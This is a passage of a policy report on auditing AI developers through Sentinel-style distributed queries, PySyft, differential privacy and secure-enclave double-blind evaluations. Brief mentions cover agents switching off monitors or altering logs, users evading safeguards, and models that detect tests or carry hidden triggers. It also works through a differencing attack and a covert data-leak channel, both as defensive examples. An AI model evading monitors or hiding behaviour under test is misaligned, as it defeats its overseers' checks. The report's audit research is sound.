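An insurer that helps show that a drug causes strokes loses little and may even save on hospital bills, but a developer that helps show that its model is dangerous may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the model. Sentinel's partners convert and check their own records and review the results before sending them, and each of these steps would give a developer a chance to protect itself.

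Anthropic's pilot shows how much a data holder can control even when it means to be helpful. The company paid for the runs and chose research groups it already knew. It excluded all customers on its business plans and all API users. Its staff helped write questions that the tool could handle, reviewed every open-ended category and made the final decision on what to share. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.33% of these categories in each study, not counting the Oxford question that Anthropic withheld, and gave a brief reason each time. The edits made because of misuse concerns covered descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, which are sensible to keep from the public but which a safety auditor would particularly want to see.

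None of this suggests that Anthropic distorted the results. Its contracts let the researchers publish findings that were inconvenient for the company, and it released the same data they had received. Anthropic also says that the tool tends to overstate problems. But the pilot was a research programme, and the researchers had to trust that the sample was what Anthropic said it was. An audit would need an independent way to confirm this.

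Drug regulation depends less on manufacturers because other people also have access to evidence. The AI Now Institute credits doctors, insurers and whistleblowers with strengthening the FDA's monitoring, and finds that AI has few independent actors in comparable positions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) collects proposals to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, including public or pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Such rules would have changed who chose and paid the researchers in Anthropic's pilot. To confirm that the company ran the program on all the right records, an auditor would still need either technical proof of what the computer did or people inside the company who can check.

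Another repair is to query a company other than the developer. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces who holds the records when one company builds a model and others sell it. For example, Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. An auditor could send the same query to the developer and to a business customer that keeps its own logs, then compare the two counts for that customer's traffic.

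This would not work everywhere. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, the host and the seller, so there may be no second set of logs to compare. Large cloud companies are not always neutral either. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The closest match to Sentinel's arrangement would be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, running at several hosting companies that had no part in building it. Stein and colleagues note that some users would run such models on their own machines, where collecting records at scale would be difficult.

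### Too few developers to pool

Sentinel combines results from its data partners because each one sees so few cases. Suppose an insurer has a million members, one in 1,000 of them takes a certain drug, and one in 1,000 of those has a particular side effect. The insurer should expect one case, which is too few to estimate a rate. If n cases occur independently, the typical error from chance is about 1/√n of the count. Ten such insurers together would have about ten cases and an error of about 32%.

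A large AI developer may already have plenty of cases. If a harm occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, 100 million conversations will contain about 1,000 cases, and the error from chance will be about 3%. Adding a second developer of the same size would reduce that error only to about 2%. Labelling mistakes would probably matter far more than chance, and pooling won't remove them if every site uses the same flawed labels.

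Pooling would also hide differences between developers. Patients at different insurers take the same drug, so the analysis tries to remove differences between insurers. But each AI developer has its own model, users and way of keeping logs. If one developer's rate is higher, its model may be worse, its users may ask for riskier things, or its logging may be better. A combined rate would not describe any actual product, so it makes more sense to run the same query at each developer and report the answers separately, after adjusting for the kinds of requests that users make.

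Separate answers are hard to keep anonymous. Sentinel usually leaves out its partners' names, which offers some protection in a large network, but with four developers, the number of conversations alone could identify a company. A combined total can also reveal one company's figure to another. If only two companies take part, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Whether this needs fixing depends on who receives the answer. A regulator generally needs to know which company has the problem, so hiding the name would defeat the purpose of an audit. The public could receive rounded figures or a statement of whether each company met a standard. Publishing the names may sometimes be better, since customers can't use an anonymous table to choose a safer product. With so few sites, the main benefit of a distributed query is that the records stay in place, and Sentinel's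 methods for combining results matter much less.

### Models and logs that change within weeks

Sentinel's partners can go for months without refreshing their data, which is fine for a drug whose formula stays the same. An AI developer may change its model, standing instructions or safety filters several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. An audit finding could therefore be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's pilot, for example, began in February 2026, used conversations from April and May, and produced its public report in August.

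Much of that delay came from the company's separate reviews of each study. A regulator could approve a query once and have it run automatically whenever the developer changes the model. Each stored conversation would need a label giving the exact versions of the model, the instructions and the filters. With these labels, frequent changes can be useful because researchers can compare use before and after each one. METR's sample in the pilot came from both sides of a model release to allow this comparison.

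Changes to the logging itself are harder to handle. If a developer installs a more sensitive filter, the number of flagged conversations may double even if users' requests haven't changed. An auditor can correct for this by running one unchanged classifier over old and new conversations, or by having the developer run both filters for a few weeks. Either method works only if the developer still has the text. If it has promised customers to store nothing, the auditor can only take measurements while conversations are happening.

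### Harms that leave no trace in the logs

An insurer's records contain both a possible cause (the drug) and a possible effect (the hospital stay). AI developers usually have only the possible cause. A log may show that a model helped write malware or gave bad medical advice, but not whether anyone used the malware or followed the advice.

The logs also lack a comparison group. Drug safety researchers often divide the number of harmful events among people taking a drug by the number they would expect if it had no effect, as *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) explains. An insurer can estimate the expected number because most of its members do not take the drug, but everyone in a chatbot's logs uses the chatbot. An auditor can compare heavy users with light users, or one version with another, but cannot learn from the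 logs alone how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

Some harms also develop too slowly to show up in a sample of single conversations. The Center for Humane Technology describes the case of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT for months. The Center, which advised the family's lawyers, cites court filings that describe how the chatbot changed over that time from a homework assistant into a confidant. It wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymised user across sessions and link conversations with information such as health scores. That would make the logs more like insurance records but would also make people easier to identify.

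*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a less intrusive approach: detecting risk factors for psychological harm in the model's replies, without analysing what the user wrote. An auditor could count the replies that contain risk factors and see whether a new version of the model produces more of them. Linking these risk factors to actual harm would still require other evidence, such as a study of volunteers who share both their conversations and their medical records.

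When a developer's own AI agent deletes a file or turns off a monitor on the company's computers, the transcript may contain the instruction, the action and the immediate result. Sentinel-style queries may therefore suit internal incidents better than harms to the public, as long as the agent has not escaped the monitored system or altered its logs.

### Waiting for reports and sending queries

Most proposals to borrow from drug safety would copy a different system, in which the regulator waits for people to report harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls such reporting a critical first step and mentions the American system for reporting vaccine reactions. More recently, the Linux Foundation has proposed an exchange whose members would report incidents involving AI agents within four business days, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

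Gailmard and colleagues make the most detailed of these proposals. They surveyed 11 systems for reporting events that range from drug reactions to near misses between aircraft. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events at first, and letting users and others report lesser ones. Honest reporters would get some legal protection, since few companies will volunteer evidence against themselves. The only lesson they take from Sentinel is that it began with narrow criteria and expanded later.

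They also acknowledge that reports say little about how large a risk is unless the regulator knows how much people use the system. If R is the number of reports, then

R = f × r × N

where N is the amount of use, r is the rate of harm per use, and f is the share of harmful events that somebody notices and reports. If reports double, the model may have become more dangerous, or it may have twice as many users, or a news story may have prompted more people to complain. A query of the logs can measure N directly. It can also estimate r for harms that the logs record, without depending on f.

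A query can miss harms that nobody thinks to ask about. Reports can reveal these unexpected harms, and many come from people the developer does not control. Drug regulators use the two together. The beta-blocker inquiry followed a single case report, and FDA describes Sentinel as a complement to its reporting system. AI regulators would need both for the same reason.

Stein and colleagues propose that governments ask companies for the data directly. The data would include the amount of use by industry and region, what people use the models for, and how often the models use tools such as web browsers. Companies could send regular totals, as British payment companies do to the UK's Office for National Statistics. This would supply much of the missing information about use. However, each company would calculate its own totals, and two companies might define "medical use" differently. With a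 distributed query, the regulator writes the definition into a single program that every company has to run.

A limited search found no published proposal that applies the whole Sentinel design to frontier developers, with a coordinating centre, a common data model and audit queries. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* proposes a similarly named "AI Sentinel", but this would be a British research laboratory. The Paragon Health Institute suggests a similar method, using distributed data networks to monitor medical AI devices. Its plan would draw on the registries of health systems, which mostly use devices built by other companies, so it largely avoids the conflict of interest.

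The closest proposal comes from the Center for Humane Technology, which names Sentinel as a model and suggests that AI companies work together on a "shared data query framework" for researchers who study how chatbots affect people. The idea takes up only a few paragraphs, and participation would be voluntary. The organisation worries that companies might withhold troubling data, but it does not describe a way to detect this. It also says the plan depends entirely on whether the leading companies are motivated to act, so it recommends collecting conversations directly from willing users at the same time.

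## Running an auditor's code on records the company keeps

AI developers have no common data model like Sentinel's, so an auditor will often have to write new code for each company's records without seeing them. OpenMined, an American nonprofit, develops PySyft, free software for this purpose. It works with Python, which most data analysts already know.

### How a question becomes an answer

OpenMined's 2023 tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* goes through an audit of a user log. The company sets up a server and loads the real log and what OpenMined calls "mock data", a version with the same columns and types of value but invented contents. The auditor can download only the mock data.

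The auditor uses the invented data to write and debug a program. In the tutorial, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote the responses in the real log, and the program scores each response for toxicity. Scores for the invented responses don't measure GPT-2's toxicity, but the auditor can use them to check whether the code works. The auditor then sends the company the code and a description of the project.

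An employee reads the code, tries it on the look-alike data and may ask for changes. If the company accepts the question, the program runs on the real log and the auditor downloads the scores. In the tutorial's code, the employee runs the program and sees the real result before the company decides whether to release it to the auditor.

A more cautious company can put the two versions of the data on separate servers. OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), the code for a later demonstration, uses this setup. Auditors connect to an outer server that holds only look-alike data. The real data stay on an inner server that outsiders cannot reach, and an employee reviews the results before sending them out. The company needs to check the code as well as the results, because a dishonest auditor could write a program that hides a customer's message in the last digits of an average.

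OpenMined compares PySyft with two older arrangements. Researchers who study confidential US government records can work at a computer in a secure building, without their own electronics, but staff review the project before sending them any results. A company can also build an interface that auditors use remotely, but it answers only the questions the company planned for. PySyft lets the auditor work remotely and ask almost anything that a Python program can compute. The company still has many ways to limit what the auditor learns.

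| Stage | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Choosing the records | Leave out products, dates, customers or columns |
| Making the look-alike data | Supply data so unlike the real records that the auditor's code fails or measures the wrong thing |
| Reviewing the code | Refuse the question, ask for a narrower one or take a long time |
| Running the program | Postpone the run |
| Reviewing the output | Withhold the answer, round it or merge categories |
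| Setting privacy rules | Limit the number of answers and their precision |

Most of these powers have legitimate uses. A privacy officer should stop a program that prints email addresses, for example, but could also delay an awkward question for weeks. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's entry in a British government collection of audit techniques, lists companies' ability to review code at their own pace as a benefit. A slow review could be a problem for an evaluator who has 20 business days to finish. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, point out that in the deployments so far, companies could deny any question, and suggest legislation as a backstop.

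In the simplest version of PySyft, the auditor also has to trust that the records are genuine. OpenMined has outlined more elaborate versions that would verify this, and others that use secure enclaves to hide the auditor's test data from the company.

### What four researchers learned from two platforms

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and technology companies then formed the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms steered people towards such content, but the records needed to find out were private. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced a project to develop OpenMined's tools, with New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter as partners. By the time the first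 phase ended in November 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft to query LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

LinkedIn made about 70 million rows available to the researchers. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, whose privacy software LinkedIn required them to use. The researchers asked whether viewing activity differed among 18 industries and whether the choice of algorithm affected which job advertisements people saw. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent on LinkedIn as in US employment. The paper presents this as evidence that the method can uncover algorithmic bias, but the same gap would appear if office workers used LinkedIn more.

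The researchers also used the software to compare two LinkedIn ranking algorithms by their Gini coefficients, which are 0 when every item gets equal exposure and close to 1 when a single item gets nearly all of it. The AI ranker scored 0.31 and the traditional one 0.28, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, so the two may hardly have differed.

At Dailymotion, the researchers studied 10 million recommendation records to see how three algorithms handled suggestive videos. The company's "suggestiveness score" combined signs of violence and sexual content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range, while the other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Beers and Toner report that, overall, the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. However, the main algorithm gave 75% of its recommendations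 to the top 10% of videos.

Outsiders could hardly have learned these things from the public websites. But neither study measured terrorist content, which was the reason for the project, and the finding about suggestive videos depends on the accuracy of Dailymotion's score. Most of the evidence that the method worked comes from OpenMined. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* lists the four people who wrote the project's technical report, and the 2025 paper lists all four as affiliated with OpenMined.

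To protect users, LinkedIn required differential privacy, which adds random errors of a chosen size to each answer, while Dailymotion had its data governance team approve every query by hand. OpenMined's entry in the British collection describes all the answers as differentially private, but Wagh and colleagues mention differential privacy for only one of the Dailymotion measures.

### When look-alike data mislead

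According to Wagh and colleagues, the LinkedIn researchers could not have written working queries without look-alike data, but it also gave them a false picture of the real log. The look-alike log was smaller, and its values followed a bell curve with few extremes, while the real values had long tails and many outliers. A program that discards extreme values as probable errors would remove almost nothing from the look-alike log but might remove the heaviest users from the real one. The researchers had to send further requests to learn what the real data were like.

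If an auditor may ask only a limited number of questions, each of those extra requests leaves one fewer for the audit itself. The company could prevent some of these requests by describing the real data more fully, for instance by giving each column's range and share of missing values. An auditor can also practise on public chatbot logs, although these sometimes misled the researchers in Anthropic's pilot too.

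The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* reports that synthetic data tend to hide disparities between groups. In PySyft, this affects how the auditor writes the program, but the final answer still comes from the real records. The same study found that anonymised or incomplete data can also hide disparities, which is a problem if the company removes columns before the audit. Incomplete data were more likely to understate a disparity, so a worrying result deserves attention even when the records are imperfect.

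### Searching a hidden training set

In 2024 OpenMined worked with EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, to try PySyft on training data. The project, described in *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 2024), took several months. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most came from public web data, but the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied a private set with many documents about the targets of the search.

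The evaluator wanted to know whether the collection contained information about three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous ones: a soil bacterium (*Bacillus subtilis*), the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The program ranked documents by how often they used a search term, with more weight for terms that were rare in the collection. It flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

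| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

The search for "subtilis" probably did best because people write that name in few different ways. For RSV, about eight out of nine flagged documents were irrelevant. The evaluator only needed a yes or no, and one relevant document is enough for a yes. But a search this imprecise could also flag documents in a collection with nothing relevant in it, and an auditor who saw only the number flagged would wrongly answer yes.

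The team could calculate these percentages because it knew which documents were relevant. A real auditor would not know this, so EleutherAI advises evaluators to measure how well a search works before sending it. It also suggests that a developer could release a small sample of documents to help the auditor understand the errors. The demonstration did not test how a company behaves when the results could harm it, and EleutherAI lists a way to confirm that the program ran on the promised data as unfinished work.

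### A research agreement with the US government

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to use PySyft and its successors. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effect on workers' productivity.

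By early December, NIST's list of announcements included no results from the agreement. In late November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, published draft guidance on a related subject, which the list does not connect with OpenMined. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the improvement in what people can do with AI's help.

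### How two harmless counts reveal one person

The answers an auditor receives, like Sentinel's summaries, can reveal facts about individuals even though the records stay with the company. Suppose an auditor asks how many accounts discussed suicide with a chatbot last month, and the answer is 1,204. The auditor then asks for the same count excluding accounts opened in Reykjavik on 3 May, and the answer is 1,203. If only one account was opened there that day and the auditor knows whose it is, the two answers reveal that its owner discussed suicide. If the two answers had been equal, the auditor would have learned that the owner had not. Statisticians call this a differencing attack.

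A common protection is to withhold any count below a minimum cell size, such as 10. LinkedIn applied such a rule when it published hiring statistics in 2020, and released fewer reports as a result, according to *A Members First Approach to Enabling LinkedIn’s Labor Market Insights at Scale* (2020). The rule would not have stopped the attack above, since both counts were over 1,000. Readers can also work out a hidden count from the total. If a table shows 60 cases in one country, 49 in another and 112 overall, the hidden figure for the third country must be 3. To prevent this, the company would have to hide a second figure.

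The company could also limit queries by capping their number or refusing any that overlap too closely with earlier ones. Overlaps are hard to detect because ten harmless queries may together single out one person even if no two of them do. Two auditors could also each ask half of a revealing pair and then compare answers. A strict cap would have hindered the LinkedIn researchers, who needed extra queries to learn what the data looked like.

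### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy makes differencing unreliable by adding random noise to the answers. The formal definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's records. A procedure M for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy.

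For a count of people, noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. If the true count is c, the probability density of releasing the value x is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x − c|)

Adding or removing one person changes c by at most 1, so |x − c| also changes by at most 1 and the density changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2, so errors average 2 in size, and 95% are smaller than 2 × ln 20, or about 6. If the noise is −3.1 on the first suicide count and +1.8 on the second, the company releases 1,200.9 instead of 1,204, and 1,204.8 instead of 1,203. Subtracting the second from the first gives −3.9 instead of 1, which reveals almost nothing about the person in Reykjavik.

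The protection holds even against someone who knows everything about all the other accounts. A single answer can multiply the odds that the person discussed suicide by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An attacker who was 50% sure beforehand could become at most about 62% sure.

Repeating a question weakens the protection. The average of 100 separately noised answers would typically be off by only about 0.3, which is close enough to recover the exact count. The values of ε therefore add up over repeated questions, and the company sets a limit on the total, known as a privacy budget. A budget of 5 allows ten counts at ε = 0.5, or 100 counts at ε = 0.05 with ten times as much noise. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a marketing system that manages such a budget automatically. In the LinkedIn audit, the company's data managers set the budget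 for each query. An auditor should negotiate the budget before the work starts, because it limits how much the audit can find out.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count people or conversations. If one person can have up to 40 flagged conversations, removing that person may lower the conversation count by 40, so the scale of the noise must rise from 2 to 80. The program can instead count accounts, or include only the first few conversations from each, but then the auditor may not learn that one user tried hundreds of times to get help with a weapon.

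Adding noise to a count protects people but not trade secrets. A count of millions of conversations that is off by 2 still reveals roughly how many the company handles, and the noise doesn't hide a confidential instruction to the model if the output also includes one. A person still has to review what leaves the company.

### The cost of looking for rare events

The noise is the same size whether the true count is large or small. At ε = 0.5, it barely changes the count of a common event but can hide a rare one.

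| True number of accounts | Error that 95% of answers stay within | Error as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 6 | 200% |

Suppose three people got real help with a biological weapon. An auditor who wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm must ignore any released figure below about 7.8. With three real cases, the released figure would exceed that threshold less than 5% of the time. The auditor could be 99% sure of noticing the cases only if there were about 16 or more. A minimum cell size of 10 is no better, because the auditor would learn only that the number was below 10.

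Breaking the count down by country or product produces more false positives. If an auditor checks 200 groups with no cases in any of them, about two will exceed the 7.8 threshold by chance. Raising ε to 2 would bring 95% of errors within 1.5, so three cases would usually stand out. But the attacker who started at 50% confidence could then reach 88%.

Some audits don't need the noise. Transcripts of a company's own agents at work may contain no customer data, in which case the company could release an exact count of how often an agent switched off a monitor. For the worst cases involving customers, a few cleared reviewers could read the flagged conversations directly.

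An auditor can also count over a longer period, because the noise does not grow with the size of the log. If three new people get dangerous help each month, the count after a year will be 36, and the auditor will almost certainly notice. But by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

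## Running a secret test on a secret model

In a secure enclave, an auditor can run test questions on a developer's model without either side being able to read the other's material. Researchers call this a double-blind evaluation. PySyft's simplest form does not suit such a test, because the developer's staff would see the questions.

Contracts and promises to store nothing do not rule out accidental leaks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

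### What an enclave does

Encryption protects files on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary processor works on unencrypted data in memory, which whoever runs the computer can normally read and copy. In an enclave, the processor prevents this by encrypting everything the enclave keeps in memory. It creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software, including the cloud company's, can read.

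Even with memory encryption, the program inside the enclave could send the data to the machine's operator. Each party therefore needs to know exactly what software is running before it uploads anything. The processor identifies that software in a signed statement called an attestation.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs a statement containing hashes of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different hash.

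As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. The firmware measures the operating system, for example, which then measures the application. A common method keeps a running value r and updates it for every layer:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(layer))

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final r depends on all the layers and their order. Software that loads later can extend r but cannot restore an earlier value, so an operator who swaps a file cannot hide the change.

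A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. To let an auditor check that, the program's authors publish the source code and a reproducible build process, which always produces exactly the same file from that code. The auditor can then read the code, build the program and compute the hash that the attestation should contain. An auditor without the time or skill to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and a single honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

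Someone still has to read the code carefully. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins, which could let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed its statement. The enclave therefore needs a modified operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen access.

Each party then checks the signed statement for itself. It sends the enclave a new random number, which must appear in the statement so that the operator cannot reuse an old statement. The statement must also contain a public key that the enclave created when it started. The party encrypts its material with this key so that only that enclave can decrypt it. Otherwise, the operator could show a valid statement from one enclave and direct the upload to another machine. The party releases its material only if the signature, the random number and all the hashes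 are correct.

### The double-blind protocol

In an old computer science puzzle, two millionaires want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. An enclave solves it by running a short program that takes both balances, outputs which person is richer and deletes everything. Both millionaires can read the program beforehand. A double-blind evaluation is harder because the developer's software and the auditor's scoring method may also be secret.

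Trask, Messing and colleagues use PySyft to manage the process:

1. The developer provides a mock interface to the model, which serves the same purpose as look-alike data in a search of logs. If the model accepts requests in a standard format, the parties can skip this step.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties request the attestation and check it.
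4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor uploads the questions and the scoring code. Everything travels encrypted.
5. Each party reads the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves or refuses the run.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one party or both, as they agreed beforehand.
7. The enclave shuts down, and its memory key disappears.

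A developer could use the blacked-out code in step 5 to steal the questions, so the protocol limits what hidden code can do. The code that runs a language model consists largely of simple operations, like addition and multiplication, from public libraries such as PyTorch. A developer may want to hide how it combines these operations, but the operations themselves are not secret. The enclave therefore confirms that the hidden parts use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data over a network or write it anywhere from which it could leave the enclave. The auditor learns that the hidden code cannot pass on the questions, but not what the code computes. The developer can get the same assurance about hidden scoring code.

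A developer could use only arithmetic on the approved list and still make the tested model more cautious than the version its customers get. The auditor therefore also needs a way to check that the tested model is the deployed one.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models, in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2 stood in for the secret model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for the secret test.

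Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. A real test would take far longer to run, but legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in 2026, according to Trask, Messing and colleagues.

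The rehearsal exposed some things that a real audit would have to hide. The outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together. According to Beers and Toner, Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code, though not the dataset. Participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

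### Testing Gemini with unreleased questions

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, fast member of the Gemini family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

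AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

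For the AVERI test, the enclave was a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Google sent in the weights. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

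The paper by Trask, Messing and colleagues describes the design, the hardware and the problems, but does not report scores or the number of prompts. Readers cannot tell how safely the model behaved or whether secrecy affected the score. One way to test the effect of secrecy would be to run the same model on AILuminate's public prompts and compare the results. The paper also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model down, and takes its figure of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article. All 30 authors belong to organisations that took part, and half of them list Google as an affiliation.

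The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the pilot. Gemini's software uses Google's own operations as well as those in public libraries, and replacing Google's operations would have been too much work for this project. The approved list therefore could not cover all of the code, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect the rest. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it, but they cannot reproduce an individual build because that requires private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

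These weaknesses matter more because Google, the developer, also ran the cloud. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but Google might have been able to read AVERI's questions by hiding a leak in the uninspected code or having its verification service approve altered software. Nothing suggests that it did either, and both would have required deliberate fraud. The pilot gives much better protection against accidents, because the questions never pass through the ordinary servers, where they might be logged and later used for training.

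The pilot was a weaker test of protection for the developer, because the weights never left Google's cloud. A developer would take a larger risk if it had to put its weights on an evaluator's machine.

An independent security firm could inspect the secret code on the auditor's behalf, but this would be slow. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google system for processing users' data privately, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. The review still excluded the underlying enclave platform, which uses AMD's technology. A company could pay for such a review every year, but probably not for every change to a model.

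### Publishing a signed result

The Gemini pilot showed how to keep a test secret, but outsiders may also want proof of the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that runs a test, produces one overall score and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. The statement goes into a public log. A regulator that had agreed to the questions beforehand could use the log to confirm that the score came from those questions, without seeing the model.

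The Cambridge team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The enclaves used ordinary processors with limited memory, so the team had to use a compressed version of the model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

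An auditor who tests a compressed model is therefore testing something slightly different from the product. The protocol can prove that the tested model is a compressed version of the product, but the auditor would still have to show that the two behave alike. GPUs with enclave support, like the one in the Gemini pilot, often make the compression unnecessary.

Other fields have similar needs. MLCommons now offers enclaves in MedPerf, its platform for testing medical AI on patient data (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). Hospitals usually hold that data and other organisations often build the models, so this arrangement resembles Sentinel more than an audit of a frontier developer would. *ManaTEE* (Sun and Choi) describes an open-source tool from TikTok that lets a company demonstrate a model's performance to a regulator without revealing the model. *Making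 AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes enclaves for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The agency wants to let an outsider check the process while hiding the model and the scoring rules from applicants, who might tailor their writing to them.

### Looking inside a model without copying it

AVERI could see only Gemini's answers. An enclave could also let an auditor study a model's internals, because a program inside it can read the weights without giving anyone a copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines ways for outsiders to evaluate a model's internals securely.

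*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an architecture for what it calls glass-box evaluation. The model runs in an enclave, and the auditor examines it through a standard set of instruments called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. These return measurements of the model's internal workings but never the raw weights. A controlled output channel limits what leaves the enclave.

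Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has a closely related design with four kinds of instrument:

| Instrument | What the auditor does | A possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Records the numbers the model computes as it runs | Looking for signs that the model suspects a test |
| Steering | Changes those numbers and watches the effect | Suppressing that suspicion to see whether the model behaves worse |
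| Expert-routing analysis | Finds which specialised parts of the model handle a request | Checking whether dangerous requests take an unusual path |
| Input gradients | Measures how strongly each part of the input affects the answer | Searching for words that set off hidden behaviour |

The output channel matters because activations can be enormous, and a rival might use them to train an imitation of the model. Suppose a model has 80 layers and computes 8,000 numbers per layer for every token. At two bytes per number, it produces 1.28 megabytes of activations per token. Exporting all the activations from 1,000 prompts of 600 tokens each would create a 768-gigabyte file, about as large as the weights of a model with 768 billion parameters at one byte each.

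If the enclave returned only one four-byte score per prompt, the same test would release 4,000 bytes, and exporting as much data as the weights contain would take about 190 million tests. But a limit on volume does not protect small secrets. The number of layers in a model fits into a single byte, so the channel also needs rules about what the auditor may measure.

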